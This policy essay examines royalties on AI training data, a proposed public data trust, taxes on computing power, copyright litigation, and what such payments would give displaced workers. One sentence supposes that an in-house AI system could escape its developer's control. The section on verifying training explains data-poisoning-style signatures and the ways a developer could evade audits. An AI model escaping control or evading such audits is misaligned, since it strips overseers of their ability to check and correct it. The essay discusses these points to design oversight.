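The automation model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas gives a sense of scale. In the earlier example, AI costs 0.30 per task, a person costs 1, and the tax that corrects the excess automation is 0.315 per task. If developers owe a 10% royalty on revenue and pass it on in full, they must charge enough to have 0.30 left:

0.30 ÷ (1 − 0.10) = 0.333

The royalty adds 0.033 to the price, about a tenth of the correction needed. Firms would automate 63.2% of their tasks instead of 66.5%. The joint optimum is 35%, which would require a royalty of 51%.

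In the model, a small charge removes a disproportionately large share of the loss, because the loss grows with the square of the excess. A tenth of the correction removes about a fifth of the loss if the royalty itself still counts as part of the total. This assumes that lost sales are a real cost, which is doubtful when prices fall. The same royalty could be too high as a remedy for a different harm. It raises the price of AI by 11%, while the best tax to help displaced workers who cannot borrow was only 5 to 7%.

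The royalty also shrinks as AI gets cheaper, though the harm does not. If the cost per task falls from 0.30 to 0.03, a 10% royalty adds only 0.003, while the correction needed is still 0.315. The royalty would have to be 91% to match that.

A 10% royalty is small compensation. A displaced worker in the example loses 0.70 in pay, and the royalty on the task she used to do is 0.033, or about 5% of her loss. If a developer with few rivals absorbs the royalty instead of raising its price, the royalty still raises money, but firms automate as much as before.

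### Whether a charge on data would lower catastrophic risk

A royalty on revenue would probably do very little to prevent a catastrophe, because a developer would pay the same rate whether it tested its models for a year or released them untested. In Gan's model of the race, the royalty would take about a tenth of both the prize for winning and the profits that a disaster would destroy, so the balance between them would stay roughly the same.

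A developer can also create the risk without earning revenue. If it keeps its most powerful system in-house to speed up its own research, it sells nothing and owes no royalty, but the system could still escape its control.

A fixed fee for data, due before training starts, would at least apply to such a system. It might delay a company short of money, but a company competing for a prize worth hundreds of billions would pay it or switch to synthetic data.

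Conditions on the use of data could reduce catastrophic risk more than the price could. Chan and colleagues propose that the trust keep hazardous material out of its main collection and require audits of the models. For example, leaving out detailed work on dangerous viruses might make a model less useful to someone designing a weapon, but it would not prevent a model from pursuing goals of its own. A safety regulator could also impose the same conditions without owning any data.

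### Data or computing power

If the public needs leverage over developers, computing power may be a better source of it than training data. Chan and colleagues themselves call computing power another lever, and say it is in some ways easier for governments to control because chips are physical objects. A large training run occupies a building full of machines for months, which is harder to hide than copying a file, which can be done without leaving a trace.

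| | Training data | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Can a government meter its use? | With difficulty | Fairly well in large data centres |
| Can developers avoid it? | Increasingly, with synthetic data | No, and generating synthetic data takes more of it |
| Does a charge discourage making more? | Not for text that already exists | Yes |
| Does its use rise as AI takes over more tasks? | No | Yes |
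| Did outsiders supply it? | Yes | No |

In *Position*, a paper on taxing AI use, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose that cloud companies, which rent out computing power, collect a tax on the tokens developers bill their customers for. A 10% tax would add 10 cents to a dollar's worth of tokens. They say cloud companies already record how much computing power each customer uses and whether it is for training or for running a finished model. They prefer this tax to one on each arithmetic operation the chips perform, which they consider equally easy to audit but a greater threat to innovation.

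Irwin and colleagues would tax only sales to final consumers, following Korinek and Lockwood's advice to avoid distorting production. A student who asks a chatbot for help with an essay would pay the tax, but a translation agency that replaces its staff with AI would not. That may be a sensible way to raise revenue, but it exempts most of the use that puts people out of work. Korinek and Lockwood also report an exception, from work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, that applies when redistributing income is expensive. A government can then do better by discouraging technology that replaces workers, even at some loss of efficiency. A tax on computing power or tokens could serve that purpose if it applied to businesses.

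Taxing computing power also has drawbacks. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* objects that a tax would raise the cost of everything that uses computing power, including drug discovery, weather forecasts and medical imaging. Companies can also move, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that taxes on capital would often need international cooperation for that reason. If a country taxed its data centres and others did not, it might lose the revenue and still be exposed to whatever the developers built elsewhere.

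For catastrophic risk, a charge on computing power has a clearer advantage. In Gan's model, the danger depends on how much computing power companies devote to making their models more capable, so charging all three companies for that use would directly affect the race. The charge would have to be high enough to outweigh the prize, and inspectors would have to tell capability research from safety research, which often uses the same machines and models.

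Outsiders supplied none of the chips, so they cannot claim them as contributors or owners. But a government can charge for the use of computing power without outsiders having such a claim, just as it can tax a mill's coal without the neighbours owning it. Coal gives off much the same smoke in any furnace, but the same amount of computing power can produce a safe model or a dangerous one. A charge on computing power would therefore slow both equally unless the rate also depended on how the models performed in safety tests.

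## The proposal for a public data trust

Chan and colleagues propose a public trust that would be a national body in a country where many developers work, such as the United States or Britain. In a legal trust, a board of trustees manages an asset, such as land or money, and must act only in the interests of the people it serves. Here the asset would be training data, and the trustees would act for the public.

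The trustees would come from many parts of society and report regularly to the legislature, but would make decisions independently of it, as central bankers do. Chan and colleagues leave open how to choose the trustees.

### From web page to licence

| Data | How the trust would get it |
|---|---|
| Public web pages | Copy them continually, perhaps starting from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web |
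| Work on sites that forbid copying | Ask the sites to let their users opt in |
| Emails, searches and posts that technology companies hold | Invite users to transfer their data, or have the government order the companies to do it |
| Examples and ratings from paid workers | Offer the workers a chance to join, or have the government make hiring platforms offer it |

The trust's staff would look for errors and personal details in the data and document what they kept. A commercial developer would then apply for a licence. The trust would negotiate a royalty and could set conditions. For example, it could limit how fast customers can query the finished model, which would make it harder to flood the web with machine-written text.

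The royalties would go into national funds. A company that trained an image generator on artists' pictures might pay into a fund that gives grants to artists. As AI takes on more kinds of work, the funds would support a wider range of people, including those who lose their jobs. The trust could keep part of the money to cover its own costs.

Chan and colleagues expect the payments to grow with automation because the royalty is a share of revenue. At a 10% royalty, $100 billion of revenue would bring in $10 billion, enough to give 500,000 displaced workers $20,000 each. But the payments could shrink if AI got cheaper. If AI did five times as much work at a tenth of the price, revenue and royalty payments would fall by half while more people needed help.

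The trust could collect money immediately, whereas a windfall tax would apply only after AI had transformed the economy, and someone would have to decide when that had happened.

### Checking what went into a model

The trust would lose its bargaining power if developers could secretly train on their own copy of the web, so its licence would restrict them to the trust's data. Chan and colleagues suggest three ways to check that they comply.

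First, the trust would hide signatures in the data. Each signature pairs a phrase with a secret continuation, for example "the harbour clerk at Tolmen counted" with "eleven blue kettles". A model trained on the data should complete the phrase this way, which other models would almost never do. The idea comes from data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples that change a model's behaviour. Chan and colleagues cite research in which altering 0.01% of a set of captioned images could make a model give a particular picture a caption chosen by the attacker.

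A good signature must be hard for the developer to find, and a model must learn it from a single pass through the data. It must also be rare in other models and do no significant harm to performance. Chan and colleagues do not know whether any method meets all these requirements. Signatures also do not prove that a developer used only the trust's data, because a model trained on both that data and a private collection would still reproduce them. The trust might become suspicious if the model performed better than the licensed data could explain.

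The second check, proof-of-learning, addresses that weakness. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and records which data it used between saves. The trust tests whether the starting weights were random, because non-random weights could mean the model had already learned from other data. It then repeats parts of the training and compares the results with the saved weights. Hardware causes small differences, but a large difference suggests that the record is false.

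Repeating all the training would cost as much as the original run, so the trust has to sample. Suppose a run costs $500 million and has 1,000 intervals between saves, 10 of which used forbidden data. Repeating 50 randomly chosen intervals would cost $25 million and have a 40% chance of including at least one of the 10. For a 95% chance, the trust would have to repeat about 260 intervals, for $130 million. Researchers have suggested checking the intervals in which the weights changed most, but Chan and colleagues concede that no method has a formal guarantee against forged records. Developers may also be reluctant to reveal their weights, so the trust might have to do the checks in secret or use outside inspectors legally bound to secrecy.

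Third, the trust would check that the model on sale is the one it inspected, since a developer could pass inspection and then train the model further on other data. If the developer runs the model on rented computers, the trust could give the cloud company a hash of the approved weights, a short code that changes if the weights change. The cloud company would refuse to run a model with a different hash.

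A developer with its own data centres could avoid that check. In that case, the trust could send unusual secret questions to both the developer's commercial model and the trust's own copy, and compare the probabilities each assigns to possible next words. Chan and colleagues admit that the trust can do little if only the developer has the final weights. Developers also update their models often, and the trust would have to check the new training data each time.

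Since 2023, researchers have made more progress on signatures than on proving how an entire training run was carried out. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang, 2026) describes a method that makes small edits to a text so that randomly chosen pairs of words occur together more often, then checks for those pairs in a model's output. The test worked on four models even when the marked text made up less than 5% of the tokens used in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training than pre-training. But a signature does not help if the developer already has an unmarked copy of the same web page.

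Cryptography could in principle let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing the data or the weights. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes such proofs as prototypes. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, consider a proof of the full training process too computationally demanding to be practical for large language models. In their method, the developer commits to a finished model, an auditor then picks some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the parts of the proof they measured took 131 seconds. The method could help show that a developer has not swapped one model for another, but it doesn't reveal everything the model learned from.

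Governments have had trouble getting even a description of the data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the EU has enforced this since August 2026. *GPAI Training Transparency*, an assessment by the Irish research group AIAL, examined 80 summaries and found vague and incomplete information.

### Why developers would join

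Chan and colleagues also consider a voluntary label, similar to Fair Trade, instead of a law requiring the trust's permission. The label would be for companies that use only the trust's data and accept its checks. A 10% royalty would cost a developer with $10 billion in revenue $1 billion a year, so the label would have to bring in at least that much extra profit. That seems unlikely if most customers choose a model by its quality and price.

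The trust would also supply developers with clean, documented data, and they might face less blame for harms that came from it. Most web pages carry no licence, so their authors keep all rights by default. If a law let the trust license those pages, developers would gain legal certainty that they could not easily get elsewhere.

The value of that certainty depends on what developers can already use for free. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025), which catalogues 78 data deals, treats free collections such as Common Crawl as a baseline that paid data has to compete with. If developers may lawfully train on the free version, the trust can charge them little more than the value of its cleaning and paperwork. The voluntary incentives are therefore probably too weak to support a large royalty without a law to back them.

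### Capture, cost and leaks

Passing such a law would take considerable political will. Chan and colleagues thought in 2023 that the will might already exist, because ChatGPT had made AI a public issue and governments were looking for ways to regulate it. But people who support regulating AI may not support a public body that holds their emails.

Developers have the money to lobby the government, corrupt trustees or buy off people who hold data. To guard against this, Chan and colleagues propose strict rules on conflicts of interest, disclosure of the board's funding and regular outside reviews. These rules would not remove the conflict created by the royalty. The trust's income would rise with AI sales, including sales to firms that replace their staff, so trustees might hesitate to impose a condition that reduced those sales.

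The government could capture the trust too. It might demand private data to build a model for its intelligence services, or have the trust remove politically awkward facts from the training data. Chan and colleagues suggest that royalties could make the trust less dependent on government money, but royalties would also make it more dependent on developers.

The trust would be expensive to run, because it would have to copy the web, hire skilled engineers and repeat parts of many companies' training runs. Chan and colleagues do not estimate the total cost. To limit the work, they largely ignore small teams, whose models would be hard to track. They also expect open-source developers to stay behind the largest companies. A company could still give forbidden data to a non-profit and have it train the model, but they think the trust's checks should catch the company when it puts that model on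 sale.

Leaks are harder to prevent, because developers need their own copy of the data for training. If a developer passes it on, the trust can only punish the developer afterwards, though hidden signatures would help to trace the source. Mercor, a company that sells training data to developers, has already suffered a 4-terabyte data leak and faced a class action, according to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the data industry.

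A leak would be most harmful if it exposed emails and other private records. Chan and colleagues argue that technology companies already hold this data without meaningful consent, since many users never read the terms of service. They also say a trust could let people ask in one place for their data to be removed from every commercial model, although researchers are still working out how to remove one person's influence from a trained model. Neither point shows that people would want a second organisation to have their emails. In focus groups for Ipsos' *National Data Library Report* (2026), which the British government commissioned for a different project, participants wanted to know who could access which data, and for what purposes.

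### Developers that move abroad

Chan and colleagues do not discuss what happens if developers leave. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a survey of attitudes to AI, notes that requiring permission for all training data can put a country's companies at a disadvantage, because rivals in countries with looser copyright laws can use much more data.

A country could reduce the incentive to leave by charging a royalty on sales within its borders, wherever the developer trained the model. Suppose a developer earns $100 billion a year worldwide, $30 billion of it in the country with the trust. If a 10% royalty applies only to models trained there, the developer can save $10 billion by training elsewhere. If the royalty applies to all sales in the country, the developer still owes $3 billion after it moves, and can avoid that only by giving up $30 billion in sales.

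This would do more to protect the trust's income than to protect its control over data. Inspectors would find it harder to examine training records in a foreign data centre, and the trust would have no power over models sold only in other countries.

### How much human data developers still need

The trust also has little bargaining power if developers can make their own data. Developers have found substitutes for some web text since 2023, but they also spend heavily on people who produce new data to order.

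Developers can have a model rewrite existing web pages for use in pre-training. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that the best training mix tends towards about 30% rephrased text, with the rest ordinary text. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a small model pre-trained entirely on synthetic text, starting from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. It did better than the same model pre-trained on web data. The model had only 600 million weights, far fewer than frontier models, so the method may not work as well for the largest systems. If it does, developers could get the human text they need from Wikipedia, which already allows free reuse.

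In later training, developers can use tasks whose answers a computer can check. For example, a model tries to write a program many times, the computer runs each attempt, and training reinforces the ones that work, so nobody has to write a model answer. But most work has no such test, because no program can tell whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. AI companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed grading criteria, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature on the people who do this work.

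Even automated checks require careful human work. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tests, and that a review of 138 of its tasks found serious problems in 59.4% of them.

Spending on this work is still growing. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models. These figures come from *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to the experts. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that recruiters have advertised $400 an hour for lawyers. *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers also spend about $500 million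 a year with American data-labelling firms.

But developers are becoming choosier about the data they buy. 虎嗅网 reports that they now test whether it improves their models, and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. Some researchers think that simulated software in which models practise tasks may replace human feedback in some areas. In July 2026, Mercor itself bought a company that designs such simulations.

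Developers thus still depend on people, but increasingly on experts they pay under contract to produce new work. The trust could copy the public web most easily, but doing so would give it less bargaining power than it would have in 2023. To have that much power now, it would have to control the experts' work, and the public has a much weaker claim to work that developers have paid for in full.

User data might give the trust a better position. Chinese developers offer 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) for a record of how someone used an application, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete recording of a work task. The users who supply these records often get nothing for them. This data also raises the most serious privacy concerns.

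### Cooperatives and collective bargaining

A data cooperative would avoid compulsion, since its members would choose to pool their data and appoint someone to negotiate for them. Ten thousand novelists have more bargaining power together than separately, but still not much if a developer can train on a million other books. A cooperative is more promising where its members have private data with few substitutes, such as the medical records of people with a rare disease.

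Those patients would not necessarily have to hand over their records. Wagh and colleagues built a system that leaves the data with its holders. In one test, it calculated health statistics for 1,000 participants without letting anyone reconstruct an individual's record. Calculating statistics is much easier than training a frontier model, so this method does not solve the trust's problem with leaks.

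People paid to produce data could bargain collectively over wages and conditions. A strike would immediately cut off new data, which gives them one advantage over authors, whose books developers may already have copied.

But they are hard to organise. 凤凰网 describes a writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who lost her work to ChatGPT and then took a job through Mercor writing model answers for a chatbot. Managers never told her whose chatbot it was. The project paused two days after she started and was later cancelled. About 30,000 professionals work through Mercor each week, and if many of them move between short projects like hers, they have little chance to meet. A union could demand notice and severance pay for Katya, but it would not represent a call-centre worker who loses her job to the finished system.

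### Dutch, British and Indian schemes

The Netherlands has put part of the idea into practice. Its economics ministry set aside €13.5 million for GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, according to CIO Platform's *Dutch GPT‑NL is ready for use* (2026). The research institute TNO leads the project, which uses only data it has permission to use. Dutch news publishers agreed collectively to supply articles from more than 30 titles, according to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025). The publishers get no money in advance, but data contributors share half of the model's net licence revenue.

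The collective agreement and the revenue share both resemble the trust, but GPT-NL is itself a model and has no power over other developers. In early testing, at least two of three comparison models beat it on each of four Dutch-language tests, and it scored barely above chance on factual knowledge, according to Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* (2026). If few customers want the model, the publishers' half of its revenue will be worth very little.

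Open Future, which favours a levy on all commercial models, blames GPT-NL's results on the decision not to train on the open web. It points to Apertus, a smaller Swiss model that trained on web pages unless their owners had objected, and that did better than GPT-NL on all four tests. The two models differ in other ways too, and GPT-NL's budget was tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars a leading system costs. The results are also provisional. KB, the Dutch national library, which is helping to test GPT-NL, expects a public version at the end of 2026.

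The trust would not be short of data as GPT-NL is, because it would copy the web. But it would have to rely on either legal powers that GPT-NL lacks or the copyright rules that already let other developers copy the same pages.

Britain's National Data Library has a similar name but nearly the opposite purpose, which is to get more people to use public data. The government has backed it with over £100 million, according to DSIT's *National Data Library* (2026). Anyone may reuse most of the material under an open licence, so the library cannot withhold that material from a developer that refuses to pay. It is also at an early stage. By October 2026 it had published over 70 pages of selected data and removed more than 60,000 broken links, according to *The National Data Library roadmap* (2026). Horton's *UK public data ‘not yet usable’ for AI* (2026) reports that earlier that year the Open Data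 Institute brought together more than 100,000 public datasets in a prototype and raised serious concerns about whether they were ready for such a library.

A second British project, the Creative Content Exchange, does sell licences. It is a state-backed marketplace where museums, archives and other owners can offer digital collections to AI companies on standard terms. The Museums Association's *Museums to take part in AI marketplace pilot* (2026) lists 12 institutions for the first trial. The government wants the exchange to support itself by 2030, according to UKRI's *Creative Content Exchange*. Owners and AI companies take part voluntarily. The money is meant for the owners, and there is no fund for displaced workers.

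An Indian proposal comes closer to the power the trust would have over developers. Under a government working paper of December 2025, developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed, and authors could not refuse. Once a developer started selling its system, it would pay a fixed share of its worldwide revenue to a central body, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2025). Because the charge would apply to worldwide revenue, developers would have less reason to move abroad. Only registered copyright holders would receive money. The government had promised a second paper by February 2026, but in October it was still not ready and the committee responsible had gone silent, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

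## Copyright, licences and payments for training data

No country has set up a public data trust like the one Chan and colleagues propose, so people who want payment for training data mostly rely on copyright. Copyright lets the creator of a text, picture or song, or whoever has bought the rights, decide who may copy it. Developers copy works to train models on them, and courts in the United States and Europe are still deciding when this requires permission.

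### Fair use in American courts

US law allows some copying without permission under a doctrine called fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the work. Copying for a new purpose, such as scanning books so that people can search them, counts as "transformative" and is more likely to be fair.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three writers sued Anthropic for copying their books. The company had bought and scanned some books and downloaded millions of others from pirate websites. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that developers may train on books they have bought but may not build a library of pirated ones, as JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) explains. Alsup considered training highly transformative. He compared the writers' complaint that the model would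 produce competing books to a complaint that schools teach children to write well.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of the 482,460 books in the case, to settle the piracy claim before trial. A US court can award between $750 and $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately copies illegally, without proof of any loss, so the award for these books could have been between $362 million and $72 billion. The US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026).

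The Anthropic settlement leaves about $3,127 for each claimed book after legal fees and other costs, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Publishers get half by default if they still hold the rights. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the settlement list and stands to receive about $21 million. Authors whose books were not registered with the US Copyright Office in time get nothing, even if Anthropic downloaded the books. An appeal filed in August, partly over one such exclusion, could delay the payments.

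Anthropic's settlement is a penalty for piracy and does not create a continuing royalty. It covers past copying, but not its models' output or anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onwards. A developer that bought all 482,460 books at $20 each would spend less than $10 million, and under Judge Alsup's reasoning it would owe the authors nothing more for training on them.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case that thirteen authors had brought in the same court. Meta won, but Chhabria disagreed with Alsup about competition. He thought a model could harm authors by flooding the market with similar books, even if it didn't repeat any of their sentences. If a model trained on romance novels produces thousands of cheap romances, readers may buy those instead. Chhabria expected this argument, known as market dilution, to defeat fair use in many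 cases, but the authors lost because they had offered almost no evidence of it. Neither decision settles the law, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out that each depended on the facts before the judge.

Market dilution is the closest copyright comes to treating job loss as a harm. Most of the injury is pecuniary, because the author loses sales to a cheaper rival. Mill thought that losing to a competitor gave nobody a claim, but under Chhabria's argument authors would have one when the competitor had copied their work. The claim would still protect only sales of the copied works, so it would not help a call-centre worker who loses her job to the same model.

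### The first ruling from an appeals court

The first federal appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use came on 29 September 2026. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, had built a search engine for court opinions to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in each opinion. Ross's contractors turned thousands of these into questions and paired the questions with passages from opinions, producing about 25,000 memos to train the system.

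In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the court held that Ross's use of the headnotes was not fair use, because Ross had used them for much the same purpose as Westlaw and wanted to compete with it directly. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports that the court called the use "minimally transformative at best".

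Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reads the decision too broadly, as ruling out fair use wherever developers could buy a licence. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, noted before the ruling that the case differed from those against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Ross's system found existing passages and wrote nothing new, and it competed with Westlaw more directly than a chatbot competes with a novel. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but that lawyers expect to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately.

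The appeals court's treatment of licence fees is the part of its ruling most likely to matter in other cases. According to Mills, the court counted harm to a "rapidly developing" market for headnotes as training text. Alsup and Chhabria had both refused to count lost licence fees of this kind. The objection to counting them is that it is circular, because a copyright owner loses a fee only if the developer needed permission, which is what the court has to decide. If other courts follow the appeals court anyway, every licence a developer buys will help owners who have not sold one to argue that they lost a fee.

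About 100 authors and publishers who left the Anthropic settlement have sued separately, according to Writer Beware. Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026. Mills reports that they accuse it of copying their articles and getting around technical barriers on their websites.

### Training and chatbot answers in Europe

European Union law has a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose unless the owner has reserved that right. The EU's highest court has not yet decided how far the exception covers generative AI. Its first case on the subject is *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian publisher of news websites complains about Google's chatbot Gemini.

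An advocate general advises the court before it rules. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, published on 3 November 2026, Szpunar (2026) accepts that training involves copying but concludes that the exception generally permits it. He sees no unreasonable harm to the owners, a view closer to Alsup's than to Chhabria's. He also advises the court not to answer the questions about training, because there is no evidence that Google trained Gemini on these articles.

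Szpunar is stricter about chatbots that look up news articles to answer questions. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a chatbot can repeat the facts in an article because publishers do not own the news. It may infringe the publisher's rights if it bypasses a paywall, or if its answer follows the article's wording so closely that the user no longer needs to read the original. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. If they agree with it, Google may have to pay for news content, as Kitson points out in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026).

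A fee on chatbot answers would match the harm to websites better than a fee on training, because a chatbot takes visitors away from websites regardless of what it was trained on.

National courts have disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, because OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs. The court treated the memorised lyrics as copies that the exception for text and data mining did not cover. The same month, the High Court in London rejected the photo agency Getty Images' claim that Stability AI's image generator was an illegal copy, since the model stored no pictures. Getty had already dropped its claim about the training, which it could not show had taken place in Britain. Both were first-instance decisions, which higher courts can overturn.

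### Licences and charges for crawling

Some developers pay for data without a court order. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with the newspaper group News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years, according to The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns. Reuters reported the same year that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts. The money went to the company. Divided equally among the roughly 73 million people who used Reddit daily at the time, it would have come to about 82 cents each a year.

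Private licences favour large owners because every agreement takes time and lawyers. A developer will negotiate over a million newspaper articles but not over one person's 50 blog posts. Charging for crawling, the automatic copying of web pages, is meant to make small payments practical. In 2025, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began testing a system that lets a site's owner set a price per page. When a developer's crawler requests a page, the server replies with the price and provides the page only if the developer pays.

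At one cent a page, a blogger with 500 pages would earn $5 from each crawler that copied the whole site. She would earn nothing from copies that developers made before the charge began, or from crawlers disguised as ordinary readers. The payment depends on how often developers copy her pages, so it would stay the same if the finished model became more profitable or put more people out of work.

### Compulsory licences and levies

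Under a compulsory licence, a copyright owner cannot refuse permission but receives a fee that an official body sets. Developers therefore do not need to negotiate with millions of authors. India's stalled proposal for a compulsory licence would charge developers a share of their worldwide revenue, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee.

A levy ties payment even less closely to individual works. Chan and colleagues cite Canada, which charges a levy on blank recording media and passes the money to musicians. Because nobody can observe people copying songs at home, manufacturers and importers pay a fixed amount on each blank disc, whatever its buyer records on it.

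| Payment | Who pays | Who receives it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic settlement | A developer that used pirated books | Owners of registered books | Number of books |
| Private licence | Developer | Mostly large owners | Whatever the two sides agree |
| Crawling charge | Company that runs the crawler | Website owner | Number of pages copied |
| Indian compulsory licence (proposed) | Developer that sells its system | Registered copyright holders | Worldwide revenue |
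| Canadian levy | Makers and importers of blank media | Songwriters, performers and record companies | Number of discs sold |

The Canadian levy also shows how a levy can lose revenue as technology changes. It raised $38 million in 2004 but less than $3 million in 2016, according to the body that collects it, because people had begun to copy music to phones, which the levy does not cover. Revenue from a levy on human-written training text could fall in the same way as developers switch to synthetic data.

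### Data as labour

Copyright covers books and photographs, but people also produce data when they search, click or correct a translation. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues (2018) argue that technology companies treat such data as capital, a by-product of free services that belongs to whoever collects it. They propose treating it as work that deserves pay. In their view, a few large companies can get data without paying because users have nowhere else to take it, and users could change this by forming unions. They also hope that producing data could provide income for people whose jobs AI takes over.

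Wagh and colleagues, who draw on that paper, add that people rarely know who uses their data or what it is worth, so they cannot bargain over a price. But better information would not help most people much, because their own data is worth almost nothing to a developer.

The reason is that each additional text teaches a model less than the one before, since much of what it contains is already in other texts. Researchers at DeepMind measured this in 2022, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. In the formula they fitted, the part of a model's error that comes from limited data is proportional to

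1 / D^0.28

where D is the number of tokens in the training data. Suppose 7.5 million people each supplied 2 million of the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used for Llama 3.

| Who withdraws their data | Effect on this part of the error |
|---|---|
| One person | Rises by 0.000004% |
| Half of them | Rises by 21% |
| 99% of them | Becomes 3.6 times as large |
| All of them | No model |

If the developer negotiates with each person separately, it loses only 0.000004% by refusing to pay. Even if it paid everyone for exactly that effect, half of the contributors would together receive payment for a 14% rise in the error, though their joint withdrawal would raise it by 21%. If everyone negotiates together, they can ask for up to the whole value of the model. (The formula treats all text as equally useful. Someone with the only large archive in a rare language has a much better position.)

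A data dividend pays everybody the same amount, so nobody has to put a price on each person's contribution. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed one in 2019 to give residents a share of the wealth that companies make from their data, but did not say how large it would be.

### What a royalty would pay each person

If developers earn $100 billion a year, a 10% royalty raises $10 billion. How much that helps depends on how many people share it.

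| Who shares the $10 billion | Number of people | Each receives per year |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone on Earth | 8 billion | $1.25 |
| Every US resident | 342 million | $29 |
| A large group of displaced workers | 5 million | $2,000 |
| A smaller group of displaced workers | 667,000 | $15,000 |

A worker who moves from a job paying $60,000 to one paying $45,000 loses $15,000 a year, and a $29 dividend replaces about 0.2% of that. To pay every US resident $15,000, the royalty would have to raise $5.1 trillion. At a 10% royalty rate, developers would need revenue of $51 trillion, which is more than the US economy produces in a year. The $10 billion that funds the $29 dividend could fully compensate 667,000 displaced workers, but only if people who had lost nothing gave up their shares. Excluding them is hard to reconcile with a dividend for data, because everyone contributed data.

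The dividend is also too small to compensate people for catastrophic risk. At the American value of a statistical life, about $10 million, $29 compensates a person for a 3 in 1 million chance of death, and $1.25 for a 1 in 8 million chance. If the risk is 1%, compensation would be $100,000 a person.

### Writers, artists and people who own no works

Copyright payments go to owners, who are often not the people at risk of losing work. In the United States, an employer normally owns what its staff write on the job. A newspaper can therefore sell its archive to a developer and then use the developer's model to replace the reporters who wrote it. The reporters have no right to a share of the payment unless their contract gives them one. A call-centre worker is in a similar position if her employer sells recordings of her calls. A farmer in Ghana faces the same risk of catastrophe as everyone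 else but may never have published anything to be paid for.

Freelance writers and artists are the main group who both own works and face competition from AI systems trained on those works. In *Andersen v. Stability*, one of the cases that Faivre and Cen discuss, artists allege that developers of image generators copied their pictures without permission. Faivre and Cen also cite research finding that AI-generated works reduce demand for human creators in the short term.

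Most of these people earned little before AI arrived. In an Authors Guild survey, full-time American authors reported earning a median of $10,000 from their books in 2022. In Britain, professional authors' median income fell from £12,330 in 2006 to £7,000 in 2022, according to surveys for the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society. ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, too late to explain that fall.

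Later evidence does point to AI. In a survey by Britain's Society of Authors in early 2024, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. Respondents were not a random sample, and those who had lost work may have been more likely to reply. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) used records from the freelance website Upwork and found that, after ChatGPT's release, monthly earnings in the occupations it affected most, such as writing, fell by about 5% relative to those of other freelancers. Both studies are more than two years old, and AI systems have improved a great deal since.

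Even for this group, the payments do not match the losses. Suppose an author earns $10,000 a year from her books and AI reduces that by $2,500. If one of her books is in the Anthropic settlement and her publisher takes half, she receives a single payment of about $1,560, which covers seven and a half months of her lost income. A retired author with one book on the list receives the same amount despite losing no income. A freelance translator who worked only on instruction manuals receives nothing, because the settlement covers registered books and her clients probably own the manuals.

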